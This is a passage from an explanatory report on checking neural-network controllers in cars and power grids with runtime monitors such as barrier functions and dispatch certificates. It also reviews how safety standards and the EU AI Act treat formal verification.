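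The formula for h must be chosen so that its rate of change depends on the acceleration, which is the quantity the filter limits. The margin h = p − 10, which represents "keep at least 10 metres away", fails this test because its rate of change is −w. A car could obey the filter until the last moment and still reach 10 metres with far too much speed.

The condition can also require braking that the car cannot deliver. If the road allows braking at only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to match the lorry's speed. At a gap of 20 metres a collision is therefore unavoidable, but the formula still gives a margin of 3.3 metres and requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) lets the condition adapt to control limits that change over time, and tests the result on cruise control. The car still needs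 to know the current limit. Assuming very poor grip everywhere would remove that need, but the car would then brake much too early on a dry road.

### Three systems on the road

comma.ai's openpilot puts the smallest check around its network. The firmware runs on a separate microcontroller between openpilot's computer and the car's internal network. It starts up silent. It passes on control messages only while a flag is set, which happens when the driver turns on cruise control, and pressing the brake clears the flag at once. According to comma.ai's page *Safety*, the firmware's limits on steering follow ISO standards and mean that 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation moves the car one metre sideways.

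comma.ai tests this code thoroughly but lists no formal proof of it. The README for *opendbc*, the repository that holds the safety firmware, describes a checker for MISRA C:2012 violations, unit tests for every supported car variant and a requirement that those tests run every line. A mutation test puts deliberate faults into the code to find out whether the MISRA checker notices them. Full line coverage is worth more here than it would be for a neural network, since each limit is an explicit comparison in the code. It still doesn't guarantee that the tests try both outcomes of each comparison. Proving the firmware correct should take far less work than the seL4 kernel did, because it is mostly a set of limits. comma.ai also says that it observes ISO 26262 guidelines, but the page mentions no certificate, and it disclaims any warranty of fitness.

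The main benefit of this arrangement is that comma.ai can replace the network without changing the safety argument for the firmware. In *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, it retrained the driving model with a new architecture and removed the last conventional planner from steering. That planner had turned the network's prediction into a feasible path. The network now controls the steering more directly, but the cap on its commands is unchanged.

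NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has a much larger check. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, while what NVIDIA calls a parallel classical safety stack runs alongside it. The CLA's system is level 2, so the driver must supervise it throughout. In a diagram from NVIDIA (2025), safety guardrails either pass the model's plan to the controls or substitute a fallback plan from the second stack, which has its own perception, prediction and planning. The chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) that an evaluator goes back to the simpler stack when the system is not very confident. A switch based on confidence is weaker than the Simplex condition, because a network can be confident and wrong.

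Huang also claimed that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" had safety certification, but the certificates that NVIDIA lists are narrower. TÜV SÜD certified the operating system, DriveOS 6.0, and the core development processes to ASIL D. TÜV Rheinland carried out a United Nations safety assessment of DRIVE AV's complex electronics. These outside reviews examined the platform, but they do not establish that the evaluator switches at the right moments, and NVIDIA gives no test results for that. The system is also too large for the kind of proof that Simplex assumes. NVIDIA counts seven million lines of safety-assessed code across its platform, about 800 times as many as the seL4 kernel.

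Of the three developers, Waymo discloses least about its check, the partly learned validation layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios noted that strict standards also favour the company with the longest record. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. That result covers the whole system, and Waymo has published no comparison of its cars with and without the layer, so outsiders cannot tell how much the layer contributes.

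### Checking a dispatch

On the grid, the check can be simple arithmetic done at runtime. When demand in the toy grid is 300 MW, a monitor subtracts the flawed network's answer of 148 MW, calculates that the line would have to carry 152 MW, and rejects the answer because the line's limit is 150 MW.

On a real grid, a conventional power flow program checks the proposed dispatch. It takes the station outputs and the demands, solves the equations for the voltages and line flows, and compares them with the limits. It is much faster than a full optimisation because it doesn't search for the cheapest settings. Giraud and colleagues couldn't include the program in their proofs because it works by repeated approximation, but this hardly matters at run time, when software can put the voltages back into the power flow equations and see whether they balance. Outages are also easier to check this way.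 On the 118-bus grid, 186 more power flow calculations test a dispatch against the loss of each single line, without a separate neural network or proof for each layout.

If a dispatch fails the check, software can try to repair it. Projection replaces the dispatch with the nearest one that satisfies all the limits, which in the toy grid means raising the expensive station from 148 to 150 MW. With many lines, finding the nearest point is itself an optimisation problem, so researchers often use faster repairs that enforce only some of the limits. One of these first brings every station within its range, then closes any shortfall by raising each station by the same fraction of its spare capacity. For example, if two 200 MW stations are set to 100 and 150 MW when demand is 300 MW, they are 50 MW short and have 150 MW to spare. Each therefore rises by a third of its spare capacity, to 133 and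 167 MW. Supply then equals demand, but a line may still be overloaded.

A feasible dispatch can still cost more than necessary. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) shows how to check for this without finding the cheapest dispatch, using duality, a standard part of linear programming theory. A second network predicts a set of prices, and any valid prices give a guaranteed lower limit on the cost of every feasible dispatch.

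Suppose the cheap station in the toy grid charges $20 per megawatt-hour and the expensive one $50, and demand is 200 MW. Let g₁ and g₂ be their outputs, λ a price on demand and μ ≥ 0 a charge for using the line. If λ is at most 50 and λ − μ is at most 20, then

20g₁ + 50g₂ ≥ (λ − μ)g₁ + λg₂ = 200λ − μg₁ ≥ 200λ − 150μ

The last step holds because the line carries at most 150 MW. If the second network predicts λ = 49 and μ = 29, the lower limit on cost is $5,450 an hour. If the first network proposes 149 and 51 MW, its dispatch costs $5,530. The gap is $80, so the dispatch costs at most 1.5% more than the cheapest one. The cheapest actually costs $5,500, which makes the true gap only 0.5%, but the certificate gives a looser bound because the predicted prices are slightly off. An operator who accepts gaps up to 2% would use the dispatch, while one who insists on 1% would send the case to a conventional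 solver even though the true gap is within that limit.

Klamkin and colleagues tested this on three models of the European grid, with 240,000 demand patterns for each, as many as a one-day simulation with 10,000 scenarios would need. They trained one pair of networks to minimize the gap and another to bring the gap under 1% in as many cases as possible. The table gives the speed of the whole procedure, including fallbacks, as a multiple of a conventional solver's speed.

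| Buses | Trained for | Gap at most 0.5% | Gap at most 1% | Gap at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | Smallest gap | 168 | 589 | 1,646 |
| 1,354 | 1% target | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | Smallest gap | 109 | 333 | 1,673 |
| 2,869 | 1% target | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | Smallest gap | 82 | 707 | 959 |
| 9,241 | 1% target | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

The paper describes the share of cases that fell back to the solver only as small, but the timings allow an estimate. On the largest grid, the solver needs 711 seconds for the whole batch and the networks need 0.64. A speed-up of 925 means a total of 0.77 seconds, which leaves 0.13 for the solver, or about 0.02% of the full batch's solving time. The same calculation gives about 0.2% on the middle grid and about half on the smallest, with networks trained for 1% and a limit of 0.5%. The fallback rate is therefore highly sensitive to the tolerance,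 and a modest tightening can remove nearly all the benefit.

The speed-ups partly reflect hardware, since the networks ran on a high-end graphics processor and the solver's time was calculated for 24 ordinary processors working in perfect parallel. Still, the solver was about 250 times faster on the largest grid than a standard formulation. The network's answer can also be given to the solver as a starting point. The solver then guarantees the result, but earlier studies of this method reported speed-ups of only 2 to 25 times.

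Chen and colleagues could not prove the worst extra cost on the 1,354-bus grid in advance because none of their exact searches finished, whereas Klamkin and colleagues certified individual answers on a grid nearly seven times as large. However, each certificate covers only the demand at hand, so an operator learns that a case is bad only when it arrives. If a heatwave pushed every case into a region where the networks do badly, the batch would take 12 minutes instead of a second. That delay would be harmless for planning studies.

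The certificate uses the simplified DC equations, so it ignores voltages, and the full AC problem lacks the property that makes the lower bound exact. The certificate also allows a dispatch to overload a line, with a penalty added to the total cost. For example, if a grid costs $1 million an hour to run, a 1% tolerance allows $10,000 of extra cost. At a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt, an overload of up to 6.7 MW could pass, so an operator would still need the direct check on line flows.

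### When the check shares the network's blind spot

The most serious objection to using such a monitor in vehicles is that it may depend on learned perception. The braking formula is exact, but it needs the distance to the lorry ahead. If a neural network measures that distance and fails to detect the lorry, the monitor calculates a huge safety margin and lets the car accelerate.

In all three vehicle systems, the conventional checks depend in some way on learned components. In openpilot's standard mode, a conventional rule still controls the following distance, but it acts on the lead car that the driving model detects. comma.ai tested improved detection on 25 simulated approaches to a stopped car, which is useful for development but far too few to bound a failure rate. NVIDIA describes its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions and includes perception of the surroundings among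 them. According to its safety report, however, perception combines deep learning with traditional signal processing, and the driving software runs more than 20 neural networks. At Waymo, one part of the driving model generates both the car's proposed paths and signals for validating them.

Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours, and the checker misses one dangerous path in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million hours. If half of the planner's errors come from objects that neither component detects, a dangerous path gets through about every 20,000 hours, and improving the checker's rules won't prevent those failures.

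Developers reply that they use several kinds of sensor. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, and conventional code can process their signals, as Salay and Czarnecki proposed for obstacles within ten metres. NVIDIA promises "independent safety checks" on its driving model in *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. This is the right answer if the checks are really independent. Engineers have to measure that by counting how often both channels fail together, and neither NVIDIA nor Waymo gives such a figure in these documents. Even an independent distance check that stops a car from hitting something in its path can't tell that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

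### No safe fallback

openpilot and the level 2 CLA can leave the rescue to the driver, but a driverless car has to save itself. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 3 takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. It must steer throughout, and a car standing in a motorway lane is then a hazard to everyone behind it. Reaching the hard shoulder is safer, but requires the car to see lane markings and find a gap in the traffic. The simple trusted controller thus grows into a second self-driving system, which is roughly what NVIDIA's fallback stack is.

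The method of Mehmood and colleagues partly addresses this problem. A car could always keep a checked plan for reaching a safe place, and slow down when no such plan exists, for example before a tunnel without a shoulder. Checking the plan would still rely on perception and on predictions about other drivers.

Grids have the same difficulty on a different timescale. If a grid running 30,000 MW of generation suddenly loses 1,500 MW, its frequency falls by about 0.3 hertz per second at typical levels of inertia. Without any response, it would reach 49 hertz, the threshold for disconnecting customers, in about three seconds. A dispatch calculation is too slow to be a useful fallback, so fast automatic reserves have to act. Swissgrid's decision to keep its automatic class for critical situations therefore looks sensible.

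For decisions made over minutes, a fast solver is a good fallback, but it also makes the network less necessary. Klamkin and colleagues' timings imply that their solver needs about 0.07 seconds on average for one case on the largest grid, so a single dispatch hardly needs a network. The network is useful for batches of thousands of cases. It would also help with calculations like ERCOT's, which take long because they account for equipment failures, but a rejected answer would then have no quick replacement. Reusing the last accepted dispatch works in calm conditions, but after a line has failed, that dispatch may overload neighbouring lines.

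### Overrides and permitted mistakes

Even a correct monitor can intervene too often. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the trusted controller guarantees safety "potentially at the cost of performance". In traffic, a cautious filter leaves large gaps that other drivers fill, which forces it to brake again. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same drawback when its braking assumptions are pessimistic. False alarms are worse, since sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. A monitor that checks ten times a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks would brake unnecessarily about every 28 hours of driving, or 36 times an hour across 1,000 cars running nonstop.

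Loosening the monitor reduces false alarms but admits more mistakes. The limits in openpilot's firmware, for example, allow a car to move a metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, which corresponds to a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so a wrong steering command within the limits could take it over the line in about 0.8 seconds. After 1.5 seconds it would have moved 2.8 metres, most of the way into the next lane. A driver holding the wheel can resist sooner, but one who has to notice the error first may not do so in time.

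The firmware cannot correct omissions either. If the network fails to detect a stopped lorry and does not command braking, the commands it does send are still within the limits. Preventing the crash then depends on the driver's attention, and *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* tells developers not to alter the camera-based driver monitoring.

These weaknesses come from the choice of whether a check takes account of the surroundings. A check that uses only commands needs no perception, so engineers can test it almost completely, but it permits any mistake that is gentle enough. To catch a gentle swerve towards a cyclist, a check also needs the cyclist's position, which makes it dependent on perception.

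### Why a dispatch is easier to check than a picture

Grid operators can usually check outcomes strictly with a monitor made of conventional code. Checking a dispatch requires the demands, the line ratings and the list of lines in service, and equations connect these to the answer. The check does not depend on how the neural network reached its answer, so engineers can use networks of any size and retrain them at will. For a large class of grid calculations, building such a monitor is probably a better use of effort than proving properties of the network, provided that a solver is available for the cases the monitor rejects.

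There are no equations for checking what an image shows. A program that could reliably confirm the answer "no pedestrian" would be a pedestrian detector, so the check is as hard as the original task. Comparing the answer with another sensor or a second network gives statistical evidence, and its strength depends on how often both are wrong at the same time.

A learned cruise controller in a vehicle can be checked in much the same way as a dispatch network in a power grid. Gap, speed and braking are numbers in a known formula, so a few lines of conventional code can check each acceleration the controller requests. Even in a grid, the monitor depends on an accurate list of the lines in service, which MISO lacked on the day of the 2003 blackout.

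## Where proof fits in safety standards and law

None of the main standards, guidance documents and laws for learned components in vehicles and power grids requires formal verification of a neural network, though some recommend it and others allow it. The newest car standard relies instead on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that its system is safe enough and chooses the evidence, which can include a proof.

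ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, but it prescribes much of the content through tables of methods for each ASIL, and Salay and Czarnecki found that many of those methods do not fit a trained network. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) does not add new tables, explaining that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. It concentrates instead on principles for building each project's "assurance argument", its term for the reasoning in a safety case.

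In the toy grid, the proof that the line never carries more than 150 MW supports one claim in such an argument. The operator must also argue that demand stays between 10 and 200 MW, which requires years of meter records, and that the line's rating is right on a hot day, which requires an engineer's judgement.

One weakness of a safety case is that the company that wants to use the system also writes the argument for its safety. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. Wishful thinking is less likely to distort a proof than other evidence, but it can affect the choice of what to prove just as easily as before.

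### Three standards for one car

Suppose a car drives through a stop sign. If a memory fault corrupted the network's weights, that is a malfunction, and ISO 26262 covers the risk. If every part worked as designed but the network did not recognise a faded sign, the risk falls under ISO 21448, published in 2022, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise without any malfunction. Engineers classify driving situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, then try to shrink the two unsafe groups. A proof can help with the unknown unsafe situations that fall within its specification.

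ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI parts of a car. ISO 21448 is limited to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers others, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It leaves hazard analysis to the two older standards, and it has clauses on re-evaluating the safety argument during operation and on retraining and re-approving a model. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

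### A stop sign, from risk to evidence

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the document to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for BSI, Britain's standards body. It starts from the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which a risk analysis of the whole vehicle has to set. From this limit, and from assumptions about top speed, braking and the camera's frame rate, Hawkins derives three requirements:

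- The network detects a stop sign, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one lies within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The network places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A network's accuracy per frame does not guarantee its failure rate per 1,000 miles unless someone measures how the errors cluster. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 80 metres in six seconds, and in that time a camera taking ten frames a second can record a sign 60 times. If the network missed 5% of frames at random, the car would practically never miss a sign. But a network that fails to see a sign behind a branch will probably fail in frame after frame. If it missed the same one sign in 20 in every frame and saw all the others, it would also score 95%, and the car would drive through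 one stop sign in 20.

The requirement on false detections was too ambiguous to give to a verifier as written. It presumably means that at least 99% of frames without a stop sign must have no false detection, but its literal wording could also allow false detections in 99 frames out of 100. Even the stricter reading permits one every ten seconds at ten frames a second, so the car must wait for several detections before it brakes.

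Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one measure that engineers can use in training, called mean average precision. A network attaches a confidence score to each detection. As engineers lower the score a detection needs to count, the network finds more of the real signs (its recall rises) but usually raises more false alarms (its precision falls). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mean average precision averages that result over types of object. A detection is correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. Hawkins requires a value of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

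A network can meet that threshold without meeting the original requirements. A network that found 90% of the signs and never raised a false alarm would score 0.90, yet it would miss twice as many frames as the 95% requirement allows. Overlap in the image is also a poor guide to position on the road. Suppose a camera shows a stop sign 0.75 metres wide at 80 metres as a box 9.4 pixels wide. If the network draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the overlap is still 0.82, well above the 0.5 that many tests require. But a system that judges distance from the size of the box would put the sign about 72 metres away, an error of nearly eight metres where the requirement allows 1.2. Hawkins acknowledges that developers must justify the threshold by calculating distances from the images, but the example does not do so.

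The network must reach 0.90 under a range of conditions: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, and the data are supposed to include every viable one for each type of sign. Hawkins uses about 52,000 photographs of 43 types of German sign, or about 1,200 per type, which is too few to cover all 1,728 combinations even if every photograph showed a different one. Hawkins reports too few images with heavy rain and fills gaps with synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. Synthetic images are reasonable for training a network but weaker as evidence, because someone then has to show that generated rain affects the network in the same way as real rain.

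Other checks on the data depend on judgement. Hawkins accepts the difference between the car's camera and the one that took the pictures because their performance is comparable and their resolution identical. Staff remove German signs that do not exist on British roads, and reviewers check a random sample of the labels.

The developers train many versions of a YOLO detector, starting from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, and choose the one that best balances missed signs against false alarms. People who took no part in development then assemble a separate set of test images, including hard combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins uses DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification, to assess the effect of fog. The selected network's mean average precision stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

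Proof appears only in this step, and the step's main result, mean average precision, is still a measurement because it is an average over test images. A verifier can prove a narrower claim, that the model's answer for one image stays the same at every haze level from 0 to 0.5.

The haze level can be translated into something a driver would recognise. In the optical model of fog described earlier, k is the share of an object's contrast that is left at distance d:

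k = 0.05^(d/V)

where V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. If a haze level of 0.5 means k = 0.5, a sign at 80 metres reaches that limit when visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, a sign at 80 metres keeps only 9% of its contrast, and only signs within about 23 metres stay inside the tested range. On a dry road, that is roughly a car's stopping distance at 30 miles per hour. Hawkins's stated aim was to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, but a threshold of 0.90 shows this only if someone has measured drivers in the same fog.

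| Step | Proved, measured or judged |
|---|---|
| Stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles | Judged, in a risk analysis |
| 95% of frames, 80 metres, 1.2 metres | Calculated from judged assumptions about speed, braking and frame rate |
| Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | Judged to be equivalent |
| German pictures stand in for British roads | Judged, with some sampling |
| The network scores 0.90 on separate images | Measured |
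| It still does so up to a haze level of 0.5 | Measured, with proof possible for single pictures |
| The computer runs the network correctly | Assumed, and left to ISO 26262 |

The last row is the one where coding standards and proofs about inference code belong.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report where a network meets its requirements for only part of the input space. In this example, the most useful result of the exercise may be the report of the fog limit to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who could have the car slow down or refuse to drive in thicker fog.

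### Recommended, accepted or absent

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at ASIL C and D, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. It gives its stronger grade, "highly recommended", to methods such as inspection. In aviation, DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. Neither document requires proof, and both were written for conventional software.

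The European physics laboratory CERN has reviewed formal verification for learned components because it wants to use neural networks to control its accelerators and industrial plant. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that ISO/PAS 8800 and two ISO/IEC documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. The binding wording is weaker. Under the clauses that Hawkins reproduces, developers "shall" verify that the AI system meets its requirements, test its components alone and together, and give each test pass or fail criteria, but none of those clauses mentions proof.

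Fink and colleagues describe a workflow for writing a specification. A safety engineer states the requirement after a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into a concrete limit such as a temperature range, and a formal methods specialist writes it in a form that a tool can read. They warn that the three often misunderstand one another because each profession has its own terms and expectations. The formal methods specialist would not accept Hawkins's 99% requirement, because it is ambiguous.

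The older ISO/IEC report on functional safety and AI sorts AI technology into classes. Engineers can apply the existing safety standards to Class I as they are. For the other classes, the report sets out a three-stage substitute procedure, in which developers derive acceptance criteria for creating, validating and running the model. According to the report's introduction, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements if a known scientific relationship connects its inputs and outputs, but this is hard to show if no such relationship is known. The same distinction separates dispatch networks from camera networks. The report lists the lack of a specification written in advance among the obstacles to verification.

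That report only provides information. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part, AI specialists and functional-safety specialists are writing the series in a joint working group. Comments on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A committee draft still has to pass further votes, and a technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

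### Aviation

The aviation standard for learned components is also unfinished. A joint committee of the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a document called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that a draft was open to public comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

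A feed-forward network with frozen weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences when a chip changes the order of its additions. Proofs about a network depend on this property. The working group's page is therefore misleading about the networks that verifiers handle when it describes AI systems as "fundamentally non-deterministic", unlike other software on aircraft.

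In a 2023 project called ForMuLA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods using a neural network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part, the same kind of network that Collins proposed for the verification competition. The project treated proofs as a possible way to meet some of EASA's objectives for learned components. Those objectives are in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper covering systems that assist people (level 1) or work with them as a team (level 2). The guidance is not legally binding and does not cover level 3, where a machine acts largely alone.

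### What exists for grids

Power grids have no equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for cars. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends formal proof of software at SIL 4 and recommends it at SIL 2 and 3. Developers who leave out a highly recommended method must justify the omission. The standard also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That advice predates modern neural networks and was aimed at software that repairs itself.

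IEC 61511, the offshoot of IEC 61508 for the process industries, covers conventional power stations as well as chemical plants. Fink and colleagues point out that it does not consider neural networks in emergency shutdown systems. An engineer who wanted to use one there would have no accepted method to follow, which in practice is a strong reason not to.

Both standards apply mainly to equipment that protects people from a machine. Engineers seldom give a dispatch calculation a safety integrity level because protective relays disconnect an overloaded line regardless of the dispatch. This protects the line, but customers can still lose power. In the 2003 blackout, lines that disconnected automatically shifted their load onto others, and the outage spread.

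The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the rules for dispatch in North America, and its standards are mandatory in the United States. The standards concern the state of the grid and do not prescribe a type of software. For example, grid operators must assess the condition of the system at least every 30 minutes and keep it within limits. A utility could use a neural network for dispatch if it met these rules. NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but the paper creates no obligations.

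The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary too. Its main safeguards, a person in the loop and thresholds for falling back to conventional systems, resemble a Simplex monitor more than a proof. These safeguards suit a dispatch network, but the advice is harder to follow for a system that acts in seconds, because a person may not have time to intervene.

### The EU AI Act

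The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is the only binding law discussed here that was written for AI. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to serve as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, check data quality, document the system, build in logging, allow for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For these infrastructure systems, providers assess compliance themselves, without an outside body.

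The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Under the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, systems that serve only to optimise performance or automate a task do not meet the first condition.

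The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. On the grid, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown is high-risk. A system that forecasts demand is not, nor is one that forecasts imbalances every 15 minutes, although the Commission concedes that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category a "narrow gateway". These examples are based on the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, so they could still change.

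The Commission also excludes from the category tools that warn a control room of impending outages, reasoning that they only add to the operator's options and that a false warning causes no outage. This overlooks the risk of a missing warning, which is how FirstEnergy's alarm software failed in the 2003 blackout.

The Commission does not list dispatch networks. Their purpose is to save money, which is a reason to exclude them, but a failure could overload a line, which is a reason to include them. The Commission excludes demand forecasting because other systems handle the core safety functions, so an operator who adds a conventional monitor to check the network's output has a good argument that the network's failure endangers nobody. If that argument holds, the law would encourage operators to build monitors, though it never mentions them for this purpose.

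The obligations do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for infrastructure, but the Digital Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed even if the standards are late again, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended text does not settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change, which will matter a great deal to grid operators.

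Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are among the products in Section B of its first annex that already have their own approval laws. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The European Union expects the sectoral laws to include equivalent requirements "in due course" but gives no date. Until then, a carmaker's obligations come from vehicle type approval. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles rely on simulation, track and road tests, and audits of the manufacturer's safety concept.

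The Act does not require formal verification. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, which is closer to Hawkins's 0.90 than to a theorem. A provider could still submit a proof as evidence of robustness under Article 15. For the toy grid, a proof covering demand up to 200 MW, together with a logged check that demand stays in that range, would be stronger evidence than a test score, but the Act gives the operator no extra credit for it.
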